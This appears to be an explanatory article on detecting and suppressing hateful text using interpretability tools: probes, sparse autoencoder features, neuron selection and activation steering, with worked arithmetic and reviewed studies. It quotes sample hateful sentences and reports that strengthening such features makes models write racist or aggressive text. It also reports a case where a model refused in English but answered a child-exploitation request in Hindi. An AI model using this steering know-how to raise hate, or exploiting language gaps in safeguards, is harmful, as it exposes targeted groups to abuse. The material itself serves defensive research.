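# Using learned concept features to filter hateful content from model outputs and social media comments

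## What concept features are and how they can filter hate

People post hateful text online, and language models, which learn from what people post, can write more of it. Most filters judge the finished text, but other methods work inside the model. A language model turns each piece of a sentence into a long list of numbers. Researchers have found patterns in those numbers, called concept features, that grow stronger when a particular subject, such as hatred of a group, is present. Engineers can measure these features and change them while the model runs.

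Here are two invented examples. In the first, a post on a town forum reads "[Group] are vermin and this town should drive them out", with "[Group]" standing for the name of an ethnic or religious group. In the second, a user asks a chatbot about the foreign family moving in next door. The chatbot has written "People from that country are mostly" and is about to pick the next word.

If a hate feature is strong while a model is writing a reply, the next word may well be an insult. An engineer can weaken the feature during the computation, which makes a word like "thieves" less probable and leads the model to continue the sentence differently. A forum comment is already written, so a program instead runs it through a model, measures the strength of the feature as a score, and sends high-scoring comments to a moderator. The forum may already have a classifier, a model that only outputs a verdict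 such as "hateful" or "acceptable". If the classifier passes too many hateful comments, engineers can strengthen a hostility feature inside it so that it labels more comments "hateful".

### Tokens, layers and hidden states

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each token starts as a fixed list of numbers, called its embedding, and then passes through a stack of layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this process as a running sum, in which each layer computes something from the current list and adds the result to it. The running sum is called the residual stream, and its value for one token at a given layer is that token's hidden state. A hidden state may have hundreds of numbers in a small model and tens of thousands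 in a large one. Whatever a layer adds stays in the sum unless a later layer cancels it.

Some of these layers, called attention layers, copy information from one token's hidden state to another's, which is important for detecting hate. "Vermin" has the same embedding in the forum comment as in an advertisement for pest control. In later layers, its hidden state also contains information from the words before it, and can reflect that the comment is using "vermin" to refer to people.

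A hidden state of a thousand numbers is a vector in a thousand-dimensional space, and the linear representation hypothesis holds that models encode concepts as directions in that space. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) formalises this by writing the hidden state as a sum of vectors, one for each concept present: x = c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ. When a model processes the word "vermin", the sum might include a vector for animals, one for contempt and one for the group in question. The architecture makes the hypothesis plausible because layers read from the residual stream by linear projection and write to it by addition, so a later layer can easily pick up a concept stored as a direction. *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) traces the evidence from early arithmetic on word vectors to work on truthfulness, sentiment and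 refusal, where researchers could both detect the direction and change the model's behaviour by moving the hidden state along it.

The idea that a model represents each concept as a single direction is still a hypothesis, so "the hate direction" is a convenient simplification. *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models* (2025) points out that some features have a more complex structure than a single line. *Aligned Probing* (2025) reports that model internals vary between kinds of toxic text, such as threats, so hate is not one of the easiest concepts to describe with a single direction.

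### Reading and writing, with numbers

Suppose hidden states had only three numbers. Let the hate direction be d = (0.6, 0, 0.8), an arrow of length 1, and let the hidden state at "vermin" in the forum comment be x = (1, 2, 3). To read the feature, multiply the matching numbers and add up the products. This is the dot product:

x · d = 1 × 0.6 + 2 × 0 + 3 × 0.8 = 3.0

For the pest-control advertisement, with x = (2, 5, −1), the dot product with the same direction is 1.2 + 0 − 0.8 = 0.4. The two results are far apart even though the word is the same. This fits the linear hypothesis as *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026) states it, which is that if a property has a direction, the dot product should rise with the presence of the property.

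To write the feature, add a multiple of d to the hidden state, or subtract one. Subtracting 3d from the forum comment's state gives

(1, 2, 3) − 3 × (0.6, 0, 0.8) = (−0.8, 2, 0.6)

and a second reading now comes out at 0. The middle number has not moved, because d is zero there, so anything the model stores along that axis survives. Subtracting 5d would overshoot to a reading of −2, possibly a state that the model never reaches on ordinary text. Adding 2d would raise the reading to 5. Researchers call this kind of writing steering. In the chatbot they would subtract, in the classifier they would add.

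The example ignores overlap between concept directions. Models seem to represent far more concepts than a hidden state has dimensions, and the superposition hypothesis explains this by proposing that directions overlap. Suppose swearing has the direction p = (0, 0.6, 0.8), and a delighted, foul-mouthed football fan's comment produces the hidden state 3p = (0, 1.8, 2.4). This state contains no hate, but its reading along d is 1.92, nearly two thirds of the vermin comment's, and subtracting d from it would tone down the swearing as well. Most pairs of directions in a real model should overlap much less than these two, because a space with thousands of dimensions has room for a vast number of nearly perpendicular directions. But features for hate and swearing are the sort of pair that might lie close together.

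### The sparse autoencoder

One way to find d, which the example took as given, is to train a probe, a simple and usually linear classifier, on the hidden states of comments that people have already labelled. Another is to use the model's own neurons. *SEDATE* (2026) selects neurons that respond mainly to aggressive text and averages their activations into an "aggression signal". But many neurons respond to several unrelated things, and in the residual stream there is little reason to expect a concept to line up with any one number in the list. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) tries to address this drawback.

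Their tool, the sparse autoencoder or SAE, is a small separate network that learns to rewrite hidden states as sums of a few features from a large dictionary. Goyal, Rathi and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Bad Tokens*, who used SAEs to make model output less toxic, write it as two equations:

h = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec h + b_dec

Here x is the hidden state, and the matrix W_enc has one row for each feature. The SAE takes the dot product of each row with x, adds a constant from b_enc, and applies σ, a function that in its simplest form (ReLU) turns negative values into zero. This gives h, the list of feature activations, nearly all of them zero. The second equation uses h to compute x̂, an approximate copy of x. Each column of W_dec is a direction, and the SAE multiplies each column by its feature's activation, then adds up the results and the constants b_dec.

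Training makes the following quantity as small as possible:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ hᵢ

The term on the left measures how bad the copy is. The term on the right is the sparsity penalty, which grows with each active feature. A larger λ gives fewer active features and a poorer copy. Some SAEs replace the penalty with a hard limit. *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) allowed only 8 of 6,144 features to be active on a token. Its hidden states came from a text classifier, so the technique extends to the models that moderators would want to make more sensitive.

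Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, give the intuition for why describing each hidden state with only a few dictionary entries would produce concepts. A large body of text touches on many concepts, but any one sentence involves only a few. A dictionary limited in this way therefore tends to do well when its entries match the concepts.

An SAE feature has two vectors, a row of W_enc for reading and a column of W_dec for writing. Cunningham and colleagues forced the two to be the same. Other SAEs, including the ones that Goyal and colleagues used, learn them separately, so the vector that detects hate best may not be the one that changes the output most. The decoder column can replace d in the steering method above. Ablation instead sets the feature's activation to zero, so its column drops out of the sum. This removes only what the feature was contributing at that token. Steering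 with a fixed multiple of the column subtracts the same amount whether or not any hate is present, which is why some systems steer only where the activation exceeds a set level.

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs with up to 34 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model by Anthropic, and found features for racism, hatred and slurs. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token. The SAEs' reconstructions accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the model's hidden states, so the features may leave out as much as 35% of it. Templeton and colleagues also warned that they had not shown any of the features to be useful for safety.

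Neuronpedia, a public catalogue, has smaller examples. It lists a dictionary of 65,536 features for layer 25 of Llama 3 8B, an open model by Meta. Feature 33435 is labelled "instances of hate speech and derogatory terms targeting specific groups". A feature in layer 6 of Google's Gemma 2B is labelled "mean-spirited or aggressive language and behavior". Language models wrote both labels, which are guesses about what the features stand for. Only the Llama label mentions groups, and that difference matters for a filter.

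### Hate, toxicity, aggression and profanity

Hate speech attacks people because of a group identity. *Hateful Person or Hateful Model?* (2025) gave survey participants this example: "All [religious group]s are terrorists. Deport them all!" *xList-Hate* (Girón, Miralles and colleagues, 2026) identifies two core conditions: a target with a protected characteristic and hostility towards that target. A text without such a target may be abusive or offensive, but it is not hate speech. According to the United Nations' *Understanding hate speech*, there is no universal definition, and laws, platforms and datasets differ on what counts beyond these two conditions.

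Toxicity is a broader category than hate speech. *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online*, from Google's comment-scoring service Perspective API, defines toxic comments as rude, disrespectful or unreasonable comments that are likely to make someone leave a discussion. "You're an idiot, go away" is toxic even though it doesn't attack a group. Aggression means hostile or threatening content, whoever the target is. "I know where you park. Watch your back" is aggressive but contains no rude words. Profanity refers only to vocabulary, so a harmless comment like "Holy shit, what a goal!" can contain it.

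The categories overlap, and reasonable people will classify some comments differently. The same survey classes telling someone to stop "acting like a bitch" as offensive but not hateful. A stricter reader could call it hate, because the insult is gendered and gender is on the United Nations' list of identities. A scoring scheme can still rate harassment and hate separately. *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) scores each on its own scale from 0 to 5, where 5 is clean. Untargeted swearing lowers the harassment score by one point. A subtle stereotype without a slur lowers the hate score by one point, and a call to exclude a protected group lowers it to 1.

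Most experiments with concept features measure toxicity. Goyal and colleagues, for example, used a string of profane, vulgar and derogatory terms to look for features, then scored the model's output with Detoxify, an open-source toxicity classifier. Such results apply only partly to hate. A model could stop swearing but still write "Families like the [group] lower the tone, and a decent town would keep them out". Its toxicity score could fall a long way even though its output was just as hateful. Researchers who study hate often measure it separately. *Testing Hypotheses from the Social Approval Theory of Online Hate* (2025) examined 110 million messages from the social network Parler, measuring toxicity with Detoxify and hate with a list of slurs.

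Perspective API, one of the common scorers, is also shutting down soon. Its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives December 31, 2026 as the last day of service, after which nobody can repeat an older experiment with the same scorer.

### Threshold, recall and precision

To turn a reading such as 3.0 or 0.4 into a decision, the operator has to choose a threshold, the value above which the filter flags a comment. With a threshold of 2.0, the toy filter above would flag the vermin comment and narrowly pass the football fan's, but at 1.9 it would flag both. Operators of real filters also have to make this choice. Discourse, which makes forum software, lets forum owners set the threshold for Perspective scores and cautions that friendly swearing crosses it more easily under the standard model.

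Recall, also called sensitivity, is the share of truly hateful comments that the filter flags. Precision is the share of flagged comments that are truly hateful. Suppose 50 of 1,000 comments are hateful, and a filter flags 60 comments, of which 40 are hateful. Its recall is 40 out of 50, or 80%, and its precision is 40 out of 60, or 67%. Ten hateful comments stay up and 20 harmless ones go to the moderator. If a higher threshold makes the filter flag only 30 comments, 27 of them hateful, precision rises to 90% and recall drops to 54%. Both figures depend on who decided which comments were hateful and what definition they used.

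### How this differs from the usual filters

A word list is the simplest filter. The Parler study counted a message as hate speech if it contained at least one term from its list. Anyone can inspect this rule, and it runs quickly over millions of messages. However, it can't catch hate expressed in ordinary words, and it flags people who quote a slur to object to it.

Developers make fine-tuned classifiers, such as Detoxify, by continuing a pretrained model's training on comments that people have labelled. These classifiers do well on comments like those in their training data. According to the literature that Girón and colleagues review, their performance often drops sharply on other datasets, partly because they rely on keywords and partly because datasets define hate differently. Prompting a general language model to judge each comment requires no labelled data, and the operator can change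 the definition of hate by editing the prompt. But different models often disagree about the same comment, and their reasons are hard to check.

Feature methods use the hidden states that a model already computes. Unlike a word list, they let engineers steer the model as well as detect hate. However, in the large evaluations that Peng and colleagues review, sparse autoencoders (SAEs) did worse than simple probes and plain prompting at detecting concepts known in advance, as hate is. Peng and colleagues suggest that this may be because an SAE's copy of a hidden state holds less information than the original. A probe on the raw hidden states avoids that loss. A linear probe is also a direction in the model, so engineers can use it for both detection and steering without an SAE.

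## Finding the features and checking what they stand for

A probe learns its direction from comments that people have labelled, and the other ways of finding a hate feature also compare hateful text with harmless text. These methods may look for a direction, a neuron or an entry in an SAE's dictionary, but all of them return whatever separates the two sets of text. If the hateful texts are mostly about immigration and the harmless ones are mostly about gardening, even a method that works perfectly may return a feature for immigration rather than hate.

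### Subtracting one average from another

The simplest method needs hateful texts, harmless texts and a choice of layer. The engineer runs every text through the model and records the hidden states at that layer. She averages the hidden states from the hateful texts, does the same for the harmless ones, and subtracts the second average from the first. The output is a direction. In the toy model with three numbers, suppose the hateful average is (1.4, 2, 2.8) and the harmless average is (0.8, 2, 2). Then

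(1.4, 2, 2.8) − (0.8, 2, 2) = (0.6, 0, 0.8)

which is the hate direction d from the earlier example. The middle number drops out because it is the same on average in both sets.

Averaging over many texts removes most random variation, but some of this noise remains when the sample is small. In *Denoising Concept Vectors with Sparse Autoencoders for Improved Language Model Steering*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) tried to remove it with an SAE. They kept the SAE features whose average activation differed most between the two sets of texts, rebuilt the hidden states from those features alone, and then subtracted one set's average from the other's. They tested the resulting direction by steering Llama 3.1 8B towards six behaviours, including refusal and sycophancy but not hate. It did better than the uncleaned direction on five behaviours, by two to five of the 50 test prompts for each, and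 slightly worse on refusal. These small gains come from the best of four settings.

This cleaning doesn't remove systematic differences between the hateful and harmless texts. If the hateful texts contain more swearing, the direction will point partly towards swearing. The SAE step would keep a swearing feature because it would be among those that differ most between the two sets.

### Training a probe

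A linear probe starts from the same hidden states, each with the label of its text. Training looks for a list of weights w and a constant b that make the following score close to 1 on hateful text and close to 0 on harmless text:

score = 1 / (1 + e^−(w · x + b))

Suppose training on the toy model gives w = (1.2, 0, 1.6), which is twice d, and b = −4. The vermin comment has a reading of 3.0 along d, so it gets 2 × 3.0 − 4 = 2, which the formula converts to a score of 0.88. The pest-control advertisement has a reading of 0.4, so it gets 2 × 0.4 − 4 = −3.2 and a score of 0.04. The weights w are also a direction, which researchers call a concept activation vector, particularly when they use it to measure how strongly a concept influences a classifier.

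A probe can handle the swearing problem better than the two averages can if the training data include enough harmless swearing and enough polite hate. It can then learn that swearing adds little to the prediction once the hate itself is accounted for. If every hateful text contains swearing and no harmless text does, the probe cannot distinguish hate from swearing.

In *Death by a Thousand Directions*, Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025) trained 55 probes on Llama 3.1 8B, each for a different kind of harm, such as racial hate, employment scams or weapons. They trained each probe on 10 harmful prompts of its kind and 10 harmless prompts from Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions. On held-out data from the same sources, the probes were right 90% of the time on average.

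The 55 probes were very similar. Shah and colleagues applied singular value decomposition, a standard technique that finds the direction that best accounts for a set of vectors, then the direction that best accounts for what remains, and so on. In every layer but one, the first direction accounted for at least 95% of the combined squared length of the 55 vectors. They therefore describe the harmfulness subspace, the space that the 55 directions span, as low-rank. This means the probes for racial hate and employment scams point almost the same way.

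The model may have a general representation of harmful requests, with each kind of harm a small variation on it. But all 55 probes used the same pool of harmless text, so part of the direction they have in common could reflect the difference between Alpaca's instructions and prompts from a benchmark of harmful questions.

The racial-hate probe does not look like a good hate filter. Shah and colleagues ran it on 300 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, a dataset for testing toxic output, and listed the ten words that scored highest at one layer. The list included "quantify", "better", "statement" and "than", and only "terrorism" was obviously related to racial hate. The probes also did much worse on unfamiliar data. When they were combined into a single detector and tested on harmful prompts from another benchmark and on school mathematics problems, the detector averaged 65% accuracy, compared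 with 50% for guessing. The middle layers recognised harmful prompts better than the first and last layers.

In another experiment, they removed a probe's direction from the hidden states and trained a new probe on what was left. The new probe was also highly accurate. The first direction was enough to detect harm on familiar data, but it did not contain everything the model represents about harm, so deleting a single direction may not be enough to remove hate.

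### Picking out single neurons

Each layer of a transformer also has a feed-forward part with thousands of neurons. A neuron multiplies the hidden state by its own weights, adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple function. In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Lee, Jang and colleagues (2025) looked for neurons that are active mainly on aggressive text. They counted a neuron as active on a token if its output was above zero.

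Their method takes two large collections of text. For each neuron, they divide the number of aggressive tokens on which it is active by the number of all aggressive tokens, which gives p_a. The same calculation on the harmless collection gives p_n. They then rescale the two figures so that they add up to 1:

q_a = p_a / (p_a + p_n)  and  q_n = p_n / (p_a + p_n)

and compute the entropy, a measure of how evenly the neuron's activity is divided between the two collections:

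H = −(q_a ln q_a + q_n ln q_n)

For example, a neuron that is active on 12% of aggressive tokens and 2% of harmless ones has shares of 0.12 / 0.14 = 0.857 and 0.02 / 0.14 = 0.143, so its entropy is 0.132 + 0.278 = 0.41. A neuron equally active on both collections would have the maximum entropy, ln 2, or about 0.69, while a neuron active on only one collection would have an entropy of zero. The method outputs a list of the neurons with the lowest entropies.

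A filter also depends on which kind of text the neuron fires on more and how often it fires, and the score measures neither. Swapping the percentages gives the same 0.41, so the engineer has to look at the shares as well. The rescaling discards the firing rate, so a neuron active on 0.12% of aggressive tokens and 0.02% of harmless ones also scores 0.41, although it fires on almost no aggressive text.

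A larger problem is the choice of texts. Lee and colleagues had a language model write both collections. For the aggressive one, they gave it examples from a set of 574 harmful sentences, generated two million texts and kept the million that Perspective API scored as most toxic. For the harmless one, they took the examples from EmpatheticDialogues, a dataset of conversations about feelings. They used only conversations about eight positive emotions, such as joy, gratitude and pride, and kept the million generated texts with the lowest toxicity scores.

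The two collections therefore differ in much more than aggression. A neuron that is six times as active on the first may respond to hostility, to crime as a topic, or to any text that lacks the warm and personal tone of the second. When Lee and colleagues ran the texts through the models, they also put a request for the most violent words and actions before the aggressive texts, and a request for the most peaceful ones before the harmless texts. Attention carries information forward from earlier tokens, so some of the neurons may be responding to the request. A harder test would use the same request for both collections and choose harmless texts on the same subjects as the aggressive ones, such as a police report of an assault or an angry letter to a landlord.

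The same neurons can also raise a model's aggression, as Lee and colleagues showed in all four models they tested.

### Searching an SAE's dictionary

An SAE learns its features before anyone searches them for hate, unless its developers trained it with toxicity labels. The engineer then has to find the relevant features among tens of thousands or millions.

She can start by running a hateful sentence through the model and listing the features that activate most strongly. Templeton and colleagues mainly searched Claude 3 Sonnet this way, but the top features were often for punctuation, syntax or particular words. They got better results with sets of prompts, keeping the features that were active on every prompt about the concept and dropping those that were also active on prompts without it. Zhao and colleagues' ranking by difference in average activation is similar but uses larger sets.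 It uses the size of the difference but not its sign, so like the entropy score it can also pick out features for harmless text.

Weng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Safe-SAIL*, used a second criterion, firing frequency, to build a catalogue of safety features for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open model. To get harmless text for comparison, they took queries that contained a concept and had a language model rewrite each one without it, changing as little else as possible. This deals with much of the problem in the neuron study. One abusive query, which asked what was wrong with someone and swore at him twice, became "What is the problem with your behavior?", which keeps the subject and the question but removes the insult. They prepared 10,000 pairs of original and rewritten queries.

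Weng and colleagues then computed each feature's precision and recall, treating a query as flagged when it activated the feature. Suppose a feature is active on 30 of 100 insulting queries and on 6 of the 100 rewritten ones. Its precision is 30 / 36, or 83%, and its recall is 30%. They kept features with precision above 75% and recall above 20%, so they would keep this one. They set the recall threshold low because a single feature usually represents only part of a concept.

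The catalogue has 1,758 features in four areas, which are pornography, politics, violence and terror. It has no area for hate, and insults come under violence. It shows how finely a model can divide a sensitive subject. For example, there are separate pornography features for website addresses, slang terms and platform names. If hate is similar, an engineer should expect multiple features, perhaps with different ones for slurs, threats and particular groups, and would need to use several of them together.

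The number of features an engineer finds also depends on the SAE. Weng and colleagues trained several SAEs on the same part of the model, with different limits on how many features could be active at once. They found 366 safety features with a limit of 20, 1,160 with a limit of 200, 264 with a limit of 1,000, and none with a limit of 2,000, even though the SAE with the highest limit reconstructed the hidden states most accurately. An engineer who can't find a hate feature may therefore be using the wrong SAE.

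The quickest way to find relevant features is to search their written explanations for words like "hate" or "slur". Language models usually write these explanations after seeing texts that activate the feature, and the quality varies. Weng and colleagues tested theirs by giving a model only the explanation and asking it to predict which parts of a text would activate the feature. For explanations written by the model DeepSeek-R1, the average correlation between predicted and actual activation was 0.33, where 1 would be perfect. About 80% of the explanations passed 0.2, the team's threshold for considering a feature's behaviour interpretable, but that is not a demanding standard for a filter that will remove people's comments.

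A feature's label can fit poorly with other evidence, as it does for Neuronpedia's hate-speech feature for Llama 3 8B. Neuronpedia also lists the tokens that the feature makes more likely when it is active. The top tokens are "Bradford", "Britain" and "Birmingham", with "race" and "grooming" further down. These look more like British news about race and crime than hatred of groups in general. The list covers only the feature's most direct effect on the next token, so it doesn't prove the label wrong, but an engineer who read only the label would miss this reason to doubt it.

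### Silence on harmless text

However a candidate feature was found, the engineer still has to check that it is inactive on harmless text, that it activates on all forms of hate, and that changing it changes the model's behavior.

The first check should use harmless comments that resemble hate, such as a football fan's swearing, a victim quoting an insult or a historian describing propaganda. Random harmless text is too easy a test because most features for unpleasant concepts will be inactive on something like a recipe. Templeton and colleagues found that many SAE features respond to abstract discussion of a concept as well as to instances of it. They describe one related to gender bias that is active on text pointing out that most schoolteachers are women and most professors are men. A hate feature that behaved this way would help find documents about hate, but a filter that relied on it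 would flag a newspaper's report on racism.

A feature's strongest activations are not enough to establish what it stands for either. Its top examples may be bluntly racist texts while its weaker activations occur on something else. Templeton and colleagues therefore had Claude 3 Opus rate texts that activated a feature at different strengths, from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (a clean match). They did this for features with simple meanings, such as one for the Golden Gate Bridge. For the hate features, they note that weaker activations can correspond to subtler discrimination in at least some cases, so a filter with a low threshold might catch some of it.

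Precision in a test like Weng and colleagues' can also be higher than it would be on a forum, because half of their queries contain the concept. For example, a feature with a precision of exactly 75% on those pairs is active on one harmless query for every three that contain the concept. If it made errors at the same rate on a forum where 5% of the comments are hateful, only about 14% of the comments it flagged would be hateful. The real figure could be higher, because ordinary comments are probably easier to classify than the rewritten queries.

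### Coverage of all forms of hate

A list of activating examples contains only texts on which the feature fired, so it can't show what the feature missed. To test for misses, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, collected 15 texts that activated a feature, had a language model write 10 new texts of the same kind, and measured the share of new texts that activated it. They call this share the feature's sensitivity.

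They applied the test to a dictionary of about a million features for Google's Gemma 2 2B. Among 1,347 features that were easy to interpret, 82 fired on half or fewer of the new texts, including 23 that fired on a fifth or fewer. To check whether the new texts were bad imitations, people compared 62 texts that had failed to activate a feature with the examples that had activated it. They rated 79% of the 62 indistinguishable from the examples, compared with 83% of texts that had activated the feature, so the imitations were almost as good as the originals.

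Most features did well on this test, but average sensitivity fell from 0.92–0.94 in dictionaries of about 65,000 features to 0.85–0.87 in those of about a million. One known cause is feature absorption, in which a general feature does not activate because a more specific one is active in its place. The usual example is a mathematics feature that does not activate on algebra. A general hate feature could miss antisemitic comments in the same way if the dictionary had a separate feature for antisemitism. In larger dictionaries, a concept may also split into several narrower features.

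Even a perfect score would not mean that a feature detects every kind of hate, because Tian and colleagues generated the new texts from examples that had already activated it. A feature that responds only to racial slurs could activate on every new text with a slur and still miss "Families like the [group] lower the tone". To find such gaps, an engineer needs a test set based on the filter's definition of hate, with separate groups for slurs, threats, stereotypes without rude words and calls for exclusion. She should report recall for each group.

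A feature may also miss its concept in some languages. Templeton and colleagues found that many features in Claude 3 Sonnet respond to the same concept in several languages, but Weng and colleagues give a counterexample from a much smaller model. They asked it the same question about selling a child for sex, once in English and once in Hindi. A feature for sexual exploitation and trafficking had an activation of 0.62 on the English version and zero on the Hindi one. The model refused in English but gave a harmful answer in Hindi. This is only one case, but it is a reason to test the features in every language a forum's members write in.

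### Effects on behaviour

A feature can be active whenever hate is present without influencing the output. Researchers can test for influence by changing the feature's activation and checking whether the output changes. In 2024 Templeton and colleagues did this with a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet related to hatred and slurs. They clamped it at 20 times the highest activation they had observed, meaning they held it at that value regardless of the text. The model alternated between racist tirades and attacks on itself for writing them. In one of these attacks, it called its own output "racist hate speech from a deplorable bot".

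Raising the feature produced hateful tirades, which is good evidence that it does more than respond to certain words in the input. The attacks are harder to interpret. Templeton and colleagues suggest some kind of conflict, in which the clamp pushes the model towards text it has been trained to avoid. Another possibility is that the feature represents contempt in general. The model wrote of itself that it "should be eliminated from the internet", which is like what people write about groups in hateful comments. One experiment isn't enough to tell which explanation is right. The feature was also set far outside its normal range, and Templeton and colleagues caution that the result doesn't mean the model would write such things in ordinary use.

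Weng and colleagues changed two of their 1,758 features, one of which was a profanity feature. When they strengthened it, the share of unsafe responses to abusive queries in English rose from 0% to 97.8%. The model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell from 49.8% to 38.0%, so the change also damaged abilities unrelated to profanity. The link between the other features and the model's behaviour is mostly a correlation.

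Lee and colleagues' neurons did not clearly pass this check. If they produced aggression, silencing them should have made the models less aggressive, but it sometimes made aggressive answers more common. Some of the selected neurons may help the model recognise and refuse hostile requests, in which case they would fire on aggressive text but reduce aggressive output. Strengthening the neurons also gave confusing results. In one model, measured aggression fell at the strongest setting because the output had broken down into meaningless repetition, which the scoring instructions counted as not aggressive. A drop in the toxicity score after weakening a hate feature could likewise be misleading, so it is important to read some of the output before concluding that the filter works.

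A forum that only scores comments could use a feature that failed this third check, as long as the feature responds reliably to hate. For a chatbot, the feature has to reduce hate in the output when an engineer turns it down. The experiments on Claude 3 Sonnet and on the profanity feature showed only what happens when researchers turn a feature up.

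## Suppressing hateful text by removing or subtracting a feature

An engineer can suppress a feature by ablation, which removes only what the feature contributes at each token, or by constant steering, which subtracts the same amount at every token. When Goyal and colleagues compared these methods on two small models, steering removed much more toxicity, but at stronger settings it made one model produce nonsense.

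### The arithmetic of ablation and steering

For ablation, the engineer runs the hidden state x through an SAE, changes the hate feature's activation to zero and lets the SAE rebuild the hidden state from the edited list. The rebuilt state also lacks whatever the SAE had failed to copy, which is why O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, added the missing part back. If x̂ is the SAE's copy, h is the feature's activation and v is its direction, the result is

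(x̂ − hv) + (x − x̂) = x − hv

so ablation subtracts the feature's own contribution at that token. Constant steering uses a fixed number α in place of h:

x′ = x − αv

Goyal and colleagues set α to the feature's highest activation on the SAE's training data, multiplied by a steering strength between 0.5 and 2.5. They also tried the average activation, but toxicity features are inactive on nearly all text, so the average was close to zero and the steering was too weak.

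Suppose a hate feature has a maximum activation of 40 and the engineer chooses a strength of 1.5. Then α is 60. A token with an activation of 25 ends at 25 − 60 = −35, whereas ablation would leave it at 0. A token with an activation of 0 ends at −60, and ablation would not change it at all. (This assumes that v has length 1 and that the SAE reads the feature along the same direction.)

Setting the hate feature to a negative value affects the next word more than setting it to zero. *Word Embeddings Are Steers for Language Models* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes how a model scores each word in its vocabulary by taking the dot product of the word's vector with the last hidden state, then converts the scores into probabilities with an exponential function. Suppose the dot product with v is 0.1 for the "thieves" vector and 0 for the "friendly" vector. At an activation of 25, the hate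 feature adds 2.5 to the score of "thieves". Ablation removes that 2.5, which divides the odds of "thieves" against "friendly" by e^2.5, or about 12. Steering lowers the score by 0.1 × 60 = 6, which divides the odds by e^6, or about 400. In a real model, later layers would change these figures.

Steering also works before the feature becomes active. The unfinished sentence "People from that country are mostly" contains no insult yet, so the feature may still be at 0 when the model generates the next word. In that case, ablation has nothing to remove, but steering makes "thieves" less likely by the same factor of 400.

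Fluency suffers for the same reason. Constant steering lowers the odds of "thieves" just as much in a news report about a burglary. It also raises the odds of any word whose vector points away from v. If a word has a reading of −0.1, its odds relative to "friendly" rise about 400-fold at every position, whether or not it fits the sentence. A few such words could take up nearly all the probability.

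In *Representation Surgery*, Singh, Ravfogel and colleagues (2024) give a theoretical reason to prefer subtracting a concept to erasing it. Erasing every linear trace of toxicity might leave the model unable to tell toxic text from harmless text, and might even make it write more toxic text. They looked for the smallest change, measured by squared distance, that makes the average hidden state of toxic text equal to that of harmless text. They considered transformations that multiply the hidden state by a matrix and add a vector, and proved that adding a vector is enough to achieve this smallest change. The vector is the harmless average minus the toxic average, which is the direction from the two-averages method with its sign reversed.

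The proof covers a gentler intervention than the one in the example. It assumes the engineer shifts only toxic text, while constant steering shifts all text. It also assumes the shift is no larger than the distance between the two averages, while a strength of 1.5 pushes even the most hateful token well below zero.

### Choosing which tokens to steer

Goyal and colleagues also tested two versions that leave some text alone. Per-input steering subtracts αv from every token of a text if at least one token activates the feature above a threshold. Per-token steering subtracts it only at the tokens above the threshold. They set the threshold at a tenth of the maximum activation, which would be 4 in the example. For a text with three tokens whose activations are 0, 2 and 25, the methods give these values:

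| Method | Token at 0 | Token at 2 | Token at 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ablation | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Constant steering | −60 | −58 | −35 |
| Per-input steering | −60 | −58 | −35 |
| Per-token steering | 0 | 2 | −35 |

If the text had only the first two tokens, per-input steering would leave it unchanged. Later systems use more elaborate conditions.

The threshold seemed to make little difference. Goyal and colleagues raised it in steps from 0.1 to 0.9 and found no statistically significant change. This is surprising, because few tokens should activate a feature to within 10% of its maximum, so a threshold of 0.9 should switch off most of the steering. Perhaps the features were very strongly active on these prompts, or the comparison was too noisy to show a loss.

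### Toxicity in GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B

The experiments used GPT-2 Small, an OpenAI model from 2019, and Google's Gemma 2 2B. Goyal and colleagues gave each model the 1,199 "challenging" prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, sentence openings that tend to produce toxic continuations. The model generated 20 tokens, choosing the most probable token at each step, and Detoxify scored the result for toxicity from 0 to 1.

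To choose the features, they ran their string of profane and derogatory terms through each SAE and took the ten features active on the most tokens. They then read the explanations on Neuronpedia and discarded irrelevant features, which left three to eight per layer. They used layers 5 and 10 of GPT-2 and layers 10 and 20 of Gemma.

They compared the results with those of five other methods. One instructed the model to write only non-toxic content. Two trained the model further, either by ordinary fine-tuning or by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to prefer the harmless text in each of many pairs. The fourth, ProFS, edits the model's weights to reduce toxicity. The fifth, Han and colleagues' LM-Steer, learns a matrix that adjusts the vectors for all the words in the vocabulary.

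Ablation had a moderate effect, lowering the average toxicity score by about 0.14 in GPT-2 and by 0.05 to 0.08 in Gemma. DPO did better on both models, and LM-Steer did better on Gemma.

Constant steering reduced toxicity much more. With one feature at layer 5, GPT-2's toxicity fell almost to zero at strengths of 2.0 and 2.5, lower than with any of the five alternatives. Gemma's fell to 0.11 at a strength of 2.5, and constant steering at either layer beat the alternatives from a strength of 1.5. These figures somewhat overstate the method's effect, because the team steered with one feature at a time and reported whichever gave the lowest toxicity. When they instead chose the features that activated most on the profane string, the best one at Gemma's layer 10 reduced toxicity only to 0.32 at a strength of 2.5.

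In GPT-2, both conditional versions were weaker than constant steering, and per-token steering left toxicity 0.05 to 0.12 higher than per-input steering did. At layer 10, per-token steering also did worse than DPO. One likely reason is that a feature that responds to swear words becomes active once the swear word is in the text, so per-token steering can miss the step at which the model generates the word. In Gemma, both versions came close to constant steering, and at layer 20 per-token steering was the best of the conditional methods.

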